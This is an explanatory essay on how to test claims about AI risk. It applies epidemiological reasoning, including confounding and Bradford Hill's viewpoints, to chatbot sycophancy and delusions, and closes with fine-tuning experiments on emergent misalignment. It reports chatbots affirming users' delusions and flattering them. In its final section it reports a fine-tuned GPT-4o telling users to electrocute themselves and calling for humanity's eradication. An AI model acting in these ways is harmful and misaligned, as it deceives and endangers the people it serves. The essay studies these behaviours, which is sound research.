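# Experimental and observational evidence for claims about AI risk, from models to society

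## Three levels of AI risk claims and the two ways to test them

Most claims about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are about cause and effect. They link a suspected cause, called the exposure, to the harm that people attribute to it, called the outcome. Researchers test such claims in two ways. In an experiment, the investigator sets the exposure, usually at random, and then measures the outcome. In an observational study, the investigator records exposures and outcomes as they occur. Much of this vocabulary comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, where researchers have had to judge hazards such as cigarettes and factory dust largely without experiments on people.

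Everyday claims about AI, such as "Chatbots cause delusions", often leave it unclear what to test. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, which collects such reports, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots led users to high confidence in outlandish beliefs. But the claim could mean that chatbots affirm delusional statements, that people who talk to chatbots become more deluded, or that psychosis becomes more common in the population as chatbots spread. To test any of these, a researcher has to name the unit (the thing to compare), the exposure, the outcome and the comparison (the situation without the exposure).

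### One sentence, three claims

A model-level claim is about how a model's features, training or input affect its behavior. For example, the claim might be that delusional content in a user's messages makes a chatbot more likely to affirm the delusion. The unit is then a conversation with the chatbot, the exposure is the delusional content, the outcome is a reply that affirms it, and the comparison is a similar conversation without that content.

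Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly this comparison in *Lost in Delusion*. They used 40 real case reports to create 30 fictional personas, and had a language model play each one in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Each persona had two versions with the same opening turns and the same growing distress, but only one version held a delusional belief, such as that the AI was sentient or that the user had received a messianic revelation. When the delusion was present, fewer than 5% of the turns from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed it to any degree, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. When it was absent, every model stayed below 6%. A language model did the scoring, and its scores for this outcome agreed well with those of human annotators. The model-level claim is therefore true of some chatbots and close to false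 of others. It also goes out of date quickly. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations* describes a similar test, in which the free version of ChatGPT had 43 times the odds of a worse rating on psychotic prompts than on control prompts, and the newer paid version had about nine times the odds.

A user-level claim is that an AI system changes its users. The unit is now a person. The exposure might be a month of conversations with a chatbot, and the outcome might be how firmly the person holds a delusional belief at the end of that month. The comparison could be the same month without a chatbot, which a parent may want to know about, or with a different chatbot, which may be more useful to a company deciding which model to release.

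A society-level claim is that the spread of AI changes a population, including people who do not use it. For example, the unit could be a province, the exposure how widely its people use chatbots, and the outcome the number of new psychosis diagnoses per year. The comparison is the same province over the same years if chatbots had not spread. This outcome also differs in kind from a delusion, which is a single symptom. Psychosis may also involve hallucinations and disorganized speech, and a diagnosis requires seeing a clinician, so many people could come to hold stranger beliefs without the diagnosis rate changing.

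Even at a single level, results depend on how researchers define the outcome. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages in the chat logs of 19 users. Nearly half of the messages contained delusional ideas, according to Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a further analysis of these conversations, counts only messages that endorse a delusion and gives 28.6% for the chatbots and 15.3% for the users.

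### What an effect is

Austin Bradford Hill (1897–1991) was an English medical statistician who helped establish the randomized clinical trial and the link between smoking and lung cancer. In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, Hill declined to discuss the philosophy of causation and instead asked the practical question of whether changing some feature of the environment would make an illness more or less frequent. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, reads this as an early form of the counterfactual definition of an effect, which is now more or less standard in epidemiology.

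The definition takes one unit at one time. Let Y1 be the outcome if the unit has the exposure, and Y0 the outcome if it does not. The effect of the exposure is the difference:

Y1 − Y0

Suppose that a man who spends March talking to a chatbot rates his conviction that he is under surveillance at 70 out of 100, and that he would have rated it at 55 without the chatbot. The chatbot's effect is 15 points. If the outcome either happens or does not, such as a psychotic episode, we can write 1 for an episode and 0 for none. An effect of 1 then means that the episode would not have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot may not have been enough to produce the episode on its own, because other conditions, such as a prior illness, may also have been necessary. It can therefore be a cause in this man's case and harmless to most of its users.

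Nobody can observe both numbers, because the man either spent March with the chatbot or he did not. Asking him how convinced he was in February does not give us Y0, his conviction at the end of a March without the chatbot, because his conviction could have changed during the month for other reasons. Models come closest to an exception, because a researcher can return a model to the same starting point and give it a different input.

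For people, the usual solution is to give up on individual effects and estimate an average one, taking Y1 from one group and Y0 from another. The observed difference between the groups then has two parts:

(average outcome of the exposed) − (average outcome of the unexposed) = (average of Y1 − Y0 among the exposed) + (average Y0 of the exposed − average Y0 of the unexposed)

The last bracket is the difference that the two groups would have shown if nobody had used a chatbot. Randomization addresses this difference. If a coin decides who gets the chatbot, nothing about a person can influence the decision, so lonely people, poor sleepers and people with a family history of schizophrenia should turn up about equally in both groups. This also holds for traits the researchers never thought to measure, which is its great advantage over statistical adjustment. Chance can still produce uneven groups,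 as Höfler notes, especially when they are small.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran a user-level experiment of this type with 557 people recruited online. The exposure of interest was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. Participants had to guess the rule behind the number sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers had to be even), and over three rounds a chatbot showed them further sequences. Of the five versions of the chatbot, one chose sequences that fitted the participant's current guess, one chose sequences that contradicted it, and one used a fixed list of random even numbers. Another was instructed to flatter the participant, and the last was ordinary GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose sequences.

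With the ordinary chatbot, participants became 5.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and 5.9% of them found the rule. With random sequences, they became 56.8 points less confident, and 29.5% found it. With contradicting sequences, confidence fell by 20.6 points. The size of the ordinary chatbot's effect on confidence depends on the comparison, since it raised confidence by 26 points relative to the contradicting sequences and by 62 relative to the random ones.

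Randomization also makes the groups comparable only at the start. In this study, 16.1% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. The difference in confidence between the groups is too large for these dropouts to explain. If every missing member of the random-sequence group had gained 5.4 points, the group's confidence would still have fallen by about 47 points. A greater limitation is that the study measured overconfidence about a number game, which falls short of a delusion. Batista and Griffiths themselves describe the task as abstract and low-stakes.

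*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and shows that even this user can spiral into delusion when the chatbot is sycophantic. The mechanism is therefore possible in principle, but the simulation doesn't estimate how often or how strongly it affects actual users.

### What goes wrong without randomization

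Without randomization, the last bracket in the equation above is rarely zero. Confounding is a misleading association that arises because exposure and outcome share a cause. In an invented example, 1,000 people are lonely and 1,000 are not. Among the lonely, 600 use chatbots heavily and 10% develop delusional symptoms. Among those who are not lonely, 200 use chatbots heavily and 2% develop symptoms. Within each group, heavy users develop symptoms at the same rate as other people in that group. Overall, heavy users have 64 cases among 800 people, or 8%, and everyone else has 56 among 1,200, or 4.7%. Heavy users appear to run 1.7 times the risk, even though chatbots caused none of the cases. If a coin flip had decided who used chatbots heavily, both rates would have been about 6%.

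In this example, confounding comes from self-selection, because people choose their own exposure and loneliness influences the choice. Reverse causation is a different problem, in which the outcome causes the exposure. Hill raised both possibilities about tuberculosis. A job may promote the infection, but people prone to tuberculosis may be more likely to choose that job, or they may already have the disease when they start.

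The same uncertainty applies to *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), a July 2025 survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 that used a screening questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. The elevated-risk group was no more likely to have tried generative AI. Among those who had tried it, however, 22% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group, an odds ratio of 2.56. Heavy use may produce symptoms, or people with frightening experiences may look for someone to talk to. Of the motives in the survey, seeking emotional support had the strongest correlation with risk scores (r = 0.33), which fits the second explanation without proving it. The survey measured use and symptoms at the same time, so it cannot show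 which came first.

The two explanations can also both be true. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false output to produce delusional ideas. If they are right, a study that doesn't measure users' vulnerabilities will attribute some of their effect to the chatbot.

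Unlike surveys, chat logs record who wrote what and when. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compares two statistical models of how delusional messages influence later ones. One allows influence in both directions between user and chatbot, and the other leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fits far better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom), which is evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones. But the chatbot's messages were not randomly assigned, and a worsening illness could shape both sides of a conversation. The 19 users had also all reported psychological harm from chatbots, so their logs cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

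Medical records provide a denominator for counting cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at one US medical center and identified 28 with what they call AI psychosis. For 17 of the 28 it was a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was neutral. Two raters identified cases by reading the clinical notes for chatbot use that had worsened the psychosis, so the causal judgment is part of the definition of a case, not a result of the comparison. Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, likewise states that the case reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

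### Personal and ambient exposure

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that using a chatbot is only part of people's exposure to AI. They borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is direct, voluntary use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. Ambient exposure comes through other people's use or through institutions, whatever a person chooses. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an insurer that uses AI to decide claims, a news feed arranged by an algorithm, or a place in an emergency-room queue that depends on automated triage. In a US survey they cite, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but it would be a mistake to treat the other 43% as unexposed.

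Suppose that chatbots harm their users directly and also harm everyone a little, perhaps by filling online forums with false claims stated confidently. Even a perfect comparison of users with non-users would miss this second, ambient harm, because both groups suffer it and subtracting one from the other removes it. Measuring it requires comparing whole populations that have more ambient exposure with populations that have less. Statisticians use the term interference when one unit's exposure affects another unit's outcome.

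### Level and study design

Model-level claims tend to call for experiments and society-level claims for observation, because a laboratory can run a model thousands of times but nobody can rerun a country. However, a claim's level does not determine the study design, since the level depends on what the claim is about and the design depends on how the exposure came about.

At the model level, observation is needed to measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. An experiment with invented personas could not have measured that rate. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs,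 value judgments or actions became more common, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the rise and do not attribute it to any particular model. The kind of user who gives feedback may also have changed. Confounding is therefore a problem for model-level data too when researchers do not control the exposure.

Society-level observation needs data on both the spread of AI and the outcome. For psychosis, Ontario, Canada, has good data on the outcome. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* reports on a study of 12.2 million people there, which found that new psychotic disorders rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023 and were flat or falling among those aged 21 to 50. The rise among the young was well under way before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The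 University of Ottawa reports that diagnoses by age 20 were 74.1% higher among people born in 1990–1994 than among those born in 1975–1979, and the younger group had turned 20 by 2014. In Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026), one of the researchers says that the cause is unknown and names substance use as a leading possibility. Any study of chatbots and psychosis rates would have to separate the effect of chatbots from this earlier trend.

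A society-level experiment is harder to arrange but possible. In the invented example in the table, the unit is a town. Researchers would count diagnoses among all residents, so the result would include effects on residents who never used the product, but not effects outside the town.

| Level of the claim | Experiment | Observational study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Aquilina and colleagues add a delusional belief to otherwise similar conversations and measure how often six chatbots affirm it | Sharma and colleagues rate 1.5 million real Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs |
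| User | Batista and Griffiths assign 557 people to one of five chatbots and measure confidence and accuracy | Buck and Maheux survey young adults on chatbot use and symptoms of psychosis |
| Society | Invented example: a company draws lots to decide which 50 of 100 towns get a companion chatbot a year early, and researchers compare psychosis diagnoses among all residents | Diagnosis rates such as those from Ontario (HealthDay), which researchers would have to combine with data on the spread of chatbots |

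### Hill's nine viewpoints

Society-level researchers usually have a clear association that chance is unlikely to explain, and they have to decide whether it is causal. Hill addressed this problem in his lecture and proposed nine viewpoints from which to examine the association.

1. Strength: how much more common the outcome is among the exposed.
2. Consistency: whether different investigators find the association in different places, circumstances and times.
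3. Specificity: whether the association is confined to particular people and particular outcomes.
4. Temporality: whether the exposure came before the outcome.
5. Biological gradient: whether more exposure goes with more of the outcome.
6. Plausibility: whether existing knowledge offers a mechanism.
7. Coherence: whether a causal reading fits what researchers already know about the disease.
8. Experiment: whether the outcome changes when someone changes the exposure.
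9. Analogy: whether a similar cause has had a similar effect.

Many later authors used Hill's list as a checklist, which he had expressly warned against. In his view, none of the nine items could settle whether a link was causal, and none was indispensable. Höfler thinks Hill missed one exception: temporality is a requirement in any individual case, because a cause has to come before its effect. This matters for the 28 patients in the medical records. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of them and had triggered new symptoms in only 3 who were previously healthy. For the 18, the chatbot cannot have caused the original symptoms, so the outcome to investigate is how severe the illness later became.

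## What Hill meant by "experiment"

Hill's eighth viewpoint takes up only six sentences of the 1965 lecture. Hill said that an investigator can "occasionally" appeal to "experimental, or semi-experimental, evidence". Suppose that someone notices an association, such as a lung disease among people who work in a dusty room, and takes preventive action because of it. Hill's examples of such action were reducing the dust in a workshop, changing the lubricating oils in a factory, and giving up cigarettes. "Does it in fact prevent?" Hill asked. The investigator answers by checking whether the illness becomes less frequent. Hill said this check may reveal "the strongest support for the causation hypothesis".

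In all three examples, people first suspect that something causes an illness and then remove or reduce the suspected cause. The outcome is that same illness. None of the examples uses random assignment. A factory owner cleans the air for everyone in the room, and smokers decide for themselves whether to quit. This is probably why Hill added "semi-experimental", a term he did not define. Smokers who quit may also start to exercise or eat differently, so confounding remains possible.

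The passage closely follows the question Hill had called decisive at the start of the lecture, which was whether changing the environment changes how common the illness is. The other viewpoints help an investigator predict the answer. Under "experiment", someone makes the change and the investigator sees what happens.

Hill still did not require experimental evidence, or any of the other eight viewpoints. He put strength of association first and wrote only that the strongest support "may" come from experiment. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) goes further than his text when it says he considered experiment the most important of the nine. Hill meant all nine viewpoints to help decide whether any other explanation of the facts is as likely as cause and effect, or more likely. Ward, in *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, calls this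 reasoning inference to the best explanation. Ward considers such inferences weak when they rest on Hill's viewpoints alone, and values the viewpoints mainly as a way to pick out associations that deserve more rigorous analysis.

### Laboratory findings and coherence

Hill dealt with laboratory work under his seventh viewpoint, coherence with existing knowledge, rather than under "experiment", where many readers today would expect it. For smoking and lung cancer, he cited microscope studies that had found changes in the lining of smokers' airways, and chemical work that had isolated substances from cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals.

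Hill thought evidence of this kind could "enormously strengthen" a causal hypothesis and might even identify the responsible substance, but he wrote that its absence "cannot nullify the epidemiological observations in man". His example was arsenic, which causes skin cancer in people, although at the time nobody had produced the effect in any other animal. He made the same point about cholera, which the physician John Snow traced to contaminated water in 1854, about thirty years before Robert Koch's work on the bacterium. Hill thought the lack of laboratory evidence had made Snow's case harder to defend against critics but had not really weakened it.

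Three years before the lecture, Hill's *The Statistician in Medicine* (1962) divided medical research into experiments on animals in the laboratory, experiments on people in everyday life, and observation of what people do anyway. Hill warned against applying animal results to people too quickly, whether the results were positive or negative. Researchers' failure to give mice lung cancer with tobacco smoke did not count against the evidence from smokers, and the skin cancer they produced in mice with substances from the smoke did not prove that smoking damages human lungs. A negative result may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong animal. The discovery of the influenza virus, for example, was delayed because the usual laboratory animals are immune to influenza. By Hill's account, it came only after a technician sneezed at a ferret.

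### The nickel refinery

Hill gave his most detailed example of a changed exposure under a different viewpoint, consistency, to show that investigators can sometimes reach a firm conclusion from a single case that nobody can repeat. Around 1940 he had investigated cancer deaths among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. His colleague Richard Doll later extended the study. They compared the number of deaths with the number expected at national death rates.

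| Period | Cause of death | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1938 | Lung cancer | 16 | 1 |
| 1929–1938 | Cancer of the nasal sinuses | 11 | A fraction of 1 |
| 1929–1938 | All other cancers | 11 | 10 to 11 |
| 1929–1938 | All other causes | 67 | 72 |
| 1948–1956 | Lung cancer | 48 | 10 |
| 1948–1956 | Cancer of the nose | 13 | 0.1 |

The workers died of lung and nasal cancer far more often than other men, and of other causes at about the normal rate. In the first period, all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes.

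The refinery had made changes in 1923, long before anyone recognized a hazard. Hill did not describe the changes, but he reported no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer among men who first worked there after that year. No one had identified the substance responsible, and there was no supporting evidence from animal experiments until shortly before his lecture. Hill still doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

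Hill did not file this case under "experiment", but it fits the description well. The exposure changed, and the excess disease disappeared among the men who arrived afterwards. The case has one advantage over his dust and oil examples, because nobody yet suspected the hazard and so the refinery cannot have timed the changes in response to the cancer figures. The evidence also has weaknesses. Later recruits had less time to develop cancer, although a man who joined in 1924 had had 32 years by the end of Doll's study. Later recruits may also have differed from earlier ones in other ways. And since the refinery made several changes, the comparison cannot show which one mattered.

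The case also shows how a removal can appear to fail. All 13 nasal cancer deaths between 1948 and 1956, at least 25 years after 1923, were among men who had joined before the changes. An investigator who had looked for a quick fall in cancer among the existing workers would probably have concluded that the changes had done nothing. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* (Fedak, Bernal and colleagues, 2015) points out that, in general, ending an exposure may not reverse a disease or even slow it appreciably. Removing one of several contributing causes may also make no visible difference to the number of cases. A fall in disease after a removal therefore supports a causal claim more strongly than the lack of a fall counts against it.

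### Three readings of the viewpoint

Later authors have taken "experiment" to mean laboratory work, randomized trials in people, or the removal of a harmful exposure.

The laboratory reading is common in current research. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children*, which uses Hill's list to look for the cause of an outbreak, defines the viewpoint to include any related research based on experiments. Fedak and colleagues also include toxicology and studies of cells in a dish, partly for practical reasons. For example, the synthetic estrogen diethylstilbestrol may harm the descendants of women who were exposed to it in the womb. Studying this over several human generations takes decades, but animal studies can give an answer much sooner.

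Laboratory evidence of this kind is valuable, but classing it as "experiment" makes it easy to count more than once. Fedak and colleagues also use laboratory results to support consistency (for benzene and leukemia), plausibility (for liver toxicity) and coherence (for chromium and cancer). A single cell study could therefore appear under four of the nine headings and look like four separate reasons to believe in a cause. They recognize a related danger, that with so many types of data available, researchers can interpret each criterion to fit their results.

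The case that Hill meant randomized trials rests more on his career than on the passage. According to Weed's *Epidemiologic Evidence and Causal Inference* (2000), Hill's earlier paper *Observation and Experiment* contrasted passive observation with a new design that combined active intervention with random allocation. In 1962 Hill called experiments on people "our strongest weapon of investigation". Höfler accordingly summarizes the eighth viewpoint as the idea that causation is more likely when the evidence comes from randomized experiments.

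But the passage mentions neither random allocation nor a control group, and Hill, who had helped to establish both in medicine, is very unlikely to have forgotten them. The smoking example is especially hard to read as a trial, because Hill had complained in his 1962 lecture that a medical statistician cannot persuade thousands of people to give up cigarettes "on an experimental basis" and has to study what they choose to do. Höfler also reports that the epidemiologist Mervyn Susser took Hill's examples to mean active change, whatever the research design.

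Hill's other writing from 1965 shows that he valued trials but didn't think they were the only way to establish a cause. In a speech that November, published as *Reflections on the Controlled Trial* (1966), he reviewed studies of the drug imipramine for bedwetting. All eight uncontrolled studies were favorable, but six of the eight controlled trials were not. The difference was a strong argument for control groups, but Hill suspected that some of the controlled trials had failed because they gave every patient the same dose, which may have been too low.

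One of the more favorable trials shows what an investigator can learn by changing an exposure repeatedly. Its 23 boys wet the bed on 71% of nights without treatment, 70% on a placebo and 47% on imipramine. The figure rose to 63% when they stopped taking the drug and fell to 36% when they resumed. In the same speech, Hill urged his audience to "draw no precise line between observation and experiment". He said that believing the controlled trial was the only way to study a treatment would mean the pendulum had not just swung too far but come off its hook.

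Hill also did not consider a successful trial sufficient. *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, describes his trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis. The results were positive, but Hill did not treat them as settling whether the drug worked, because the bacteria could become resistant to it.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, find Hill's meaning unclear and consider both animal and human experiments. From his examples, they conclude that he probably meant removing a harmful exposure through an intervention or prevention program. This reading fits the text best because it explains why he asked whether an action prevents the disease, why all three of his examples reduce an exposure, and why he had already discussed laboratory findings elsewhere. It also allows for randomized trials, since an investigator could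 in principle draw lots to decide which workshops reduce their dust first. That would be "experimental" evidence, and an ordinary clean-up would be "semi-experimental".

Shimonovich and colleagues add that Hill alluded to natural experiments, in which something outside the investigators' control determines who is exposed. This makes the exposed and unexposed groups more likely to be comparable, even though nobody randomized them. The changes at the nickel refinery are an example, because they had nothing to do with a study of cancer. Shimonovich and colleagues conclude that both trials and natural experiments can substantially strengthen a causal inference.

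### A test can support the wrong cause

Rothman and Greenland also object to including experiment in a list of criteria. Their practical objection is that this kind of evidence is rarely available, as Hill conceded with the word "occasionally". Their logical objection is that experiment is a test of a causal hypothesis, not a criterion for one. A criterion is something an investigator can check about an association already observed, such as its strength, whereas a test produces new data that may contradict the hypothesis.

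This objection applies more to people who use Hill's list as a checklist than to Hill, who called its items "viewpoints", never criteria. But it usefully implies that if an experiment is a test, a successful result supports the hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses predicted a different result.

Rothman and Greenland use malaria to illustrate the problem. Suppose investigators believe swamp gas causes the disease. They drain the swamps in some areas, leave them in others, and compare the malaria rates. The rates fall in the drained areas, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis is false, because mosquitoes transmit malaria, and draining a swamp removes the water in which they breed.

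Randomization would not have prevented this mistake. If the investigators had drawn lots to choose which swamps to drain, they could have been confident that the drainage caused the fall in malaria, but not that the gas had caused the disease. To tell whether gas or mosquitoes were responsible, they would have needed an intervention that blocked only one of them, such as window screens, which keep out mosquitoes but let in gas.

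The experiment would still have answered Hill's decisive question correctly if the investigators had described the exposure as "living near a swamp". A public health official who only wanted to reduce malaria could have drained more swamps. The error matters when someone uses the explanation to choose a different measure, such as a device that removes the gas but leaves the water.

Laboratory experiments are open to similar errors. Rothman and Greenland argue that a laboratory study is often stronger than a population study because the investigator has more control, not because it examines smaller parts. They reject some scientists' belief that detailed studies of mechanisms can establish causes with certainty, while population studies can only suggest them. Experiments can go wrong even with that control, and they cite an example from physics, the supposed discovery of nuclear fusion at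 room temperature, known as cold fusion.

### Complex systems weaken most of the viewpoints

If experiments are rare, investigators have to rely on the other viewpoints. Höfler argues that seven of the nine, all except strength and experiment, become less useful as the causal system grows more complex. To apply any of the seven, an investigator needs a theory about more than the one effect in question.

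Höfler illustrates specificity with an example from the epidemiologist Noel Weiss, in which cyclists who wear helmets have fewer head injuries. If helmets are the reason, those cyclists should have about as many injuries to the rest of the body as other cyclists. If they have fewer of those too, they may be more careful riders. The reasoning works because the system is simple and everyone knows what a helmet does. When an exposure could affect many outcomes by many routes, investigators cannot tell which outcomes it should not affect.

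Biological gradient raises a similar problem. With *k* levels of exposure, a theory has to predict *k* − 1 differences between them, and the investigator has to remove the bias from each. One wrong judgment may be enough to make a true theory look false. Suppose an investigator has a 90% chance of judging any one difference correctly, and the errors are independent. With five levels of exposure, the chance of getting all four differences right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With ten levels, it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

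Höfler concludes that in a very complex system, deciding whether to apply one of these viewpoints is close to tossing a coin. This may be too pessimistic for temporality, since the order of events in a single person can be clear even when little else is. The warning seems right for the other viewpoints, and it matters for society-level claims about AI. The effect of chatbots on a population's mental health could depend on loneliness, drug use, access to doctors and much else, so a pattern that appears to fit a causal story could easily have other causes.

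Experiments only partly avoid this problem. A well-run randomized trial estimates one specific effect without requiring a theory of the whole system. But Höfler also describes a proposal by the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth to judge experiments by the strength of the intervention. They consider a change after a massive intervention more convincing, because a change after a modest one could come from the circumstances of the treatment. Höfler replies that investigators then need a broader theory again to decide which interventions count as massive. The swamp example supports this reply, because draining a swamp is certainly a massive intervention, but investigators can't tell what it changed without a theory that includes mosquitoes.

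### What follows for claims about AI

Hill wrote nothing about AI risk, so this rule is an inference from his text. A study counts under "experiment" for a claim only if it changes the exposure and measures the outcome that the claim is about. For a claim at another level, the same study counts under plausibility if it reveals a possible mechanism, or under coherence if it fits with what researchers already know.

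The rule follows from how Hill classified his examples. When a workshop reduces its dust and its workers stop falling ill, the exposure and the outcome both match the original suspicion. When a chemical from cigarette smoke gives a mouse skin cancer, the species, the organ and the form of exposure all differ from the claim about smokers. The mouse study is a real experiment, but even if it were randomized, it would still be evidence of coherence for that claim. The table applies this reasoning to two studies of chatbots and the invented town experiment from the previous section.

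| Study | Counts as experiment for the claim that | Counts as plausibility or coherence for the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| Aquilina and colleagues add a delusional belief to simulated conversations and score the replies | Delusional messages make certain chatbots affirm delusions | Chatbots strengthen the delusions of the people who use them |
| Batista and Griffiths assign people to different chatbots and measure their confidence in a number game | Some chatbots make people overconfident about a rule they are trying to guess | Chatbots cause delusions, or make psychosis more common |
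| A company draws lots to decide which towns get a companion chatbot a year early, and researchers count psychosis diagnoses | Earlier access to this chatbot raises the diagnosis rate in a town | The chatbot harms the people who use it, as opposed to others in the town |

Two claims can be at the same level and still need different experiments. The number game experiment and the claim that chatbots cause delusions both concern people, but their outcomes differ, so the experiment shows only that a possible mechanism for the delusions exists.

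Evidence of plausibility or coherence can still count for a lot, since Hill thought laboratory findings could enormously strengthen a hypothesis. But the two are hard to tell apart. Höfler suggests that results are plausible if someone can imagine a mechanism that would produce them, and coherent if they fit an established theory. Shimonovich and colleagues find the distinction unclear and see little use in treating coherence separately. For AI, distinguishing the two matters less than keeping both separate from experiment.

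Hill's arsenic example also applies to reassuring results. If a chatbot rarely affirms delusions in a laboratory test, this does not cancel evidence that its users are becoming more deluded. The comparison is imperfect, because a mouse is only a substitute for a person, whereas the laboratory can test the same chatbot that people use. A good negative result therefore counts against one mechanism, that the chatbot worsens delusions by agreeing with them. It does not rule out others, such as a user becoming ill from lack of sleep after staying up all night talking to the chatbot.

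In practice, no experiment matches a claim perfectly. Hill advised trial designers to define carefully which types of patient to admit, because any conclusion about other patients would be an extrapolation. He did not object to extrapolating, as long as investigators knew they were doing it and recognized the risk. A test of six chatbots is direct evidence about those six, and applying the results to next year's models is an extrapolation, even though the claim remains at the model level.

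The closest parallel to Hill's own examples would be a company withdrawing a chatbot, or one of its features, and researchers counting delusions among its users before and after. If delusions became less common among these users than among comparable people whose chatbot had not changed, that would be evidence under "experiment" that the withdrawal had helped. It would not necessarily show that the chatbot's flattery had caused the delusions because, as with the swamp, the company would have removed several things at once, including the flattery, the hours of conversation and the lost sleep.

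## Experiments on models

Researchers experimenting on a model can copy it exactly, change one thing in the copy and compare the two. This gives them much finer control than a company has when it withdraws a whole chatbot. Controlled fine-tuning changes the examples the model learns from, ablation changes its internal computation, and randomized prompts change the text it receives.

### Controlled fine-tuning

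Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When they asked it about other subjects, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

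Betley and colleagues used another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and 50 or more for coherence, so that gibberish would not count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that they had picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting.

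Neither rate shows by itself that the insecure code was responsible. For that, researchers need comparisons, and each comparison tests a different rival explanation.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model before fine-tuning | The model already gave such answers |
| A copy fine-tuned on secure code | Any further training on code weakens good behavior |
| A copy fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with requests that say it is for teaching or research | Flawed code is harmful training material whatever the reason for it |
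| Coherence scores alongside alignment scores | The training damaged the model, which now produces nonsense |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that the teaching version of the data set has the same answers as the original and differs only in how the requests are framed. Yet the copy trained on the teaching version did not become broadly misaligned. Flawed code is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the apparent purpose of the request makes a difference. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this copy writes insecure code about as often as the copy trained on the original data, which rules out the explanation that it simply learned less from its training.

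The same paper shows that the control copy also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the conversation opened with a statement that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model gave none under the same conditions. The teaching version seems to have at least partly tied the misalignment to a particular context instead of preventing it altogether.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of advice and instruction, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote one data set of correct answers and two of incorrect ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o three times on each set. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, so the cause is not specific to code.

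Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads so far. Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's training in good behavior, and that its earlier behavior then returns. In a family of Alibaba's Qwen models, the misaligned model and the raw model, which had not yet been trained in good behavior, assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer. The model that had been trained in good behavior but not on insecure code assigned that answer a much lower probability. But Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This counts against the simplest form of Giordani's explanation, although the GPT-4o version had still learned to be helpful and so had some good behavior to lose.

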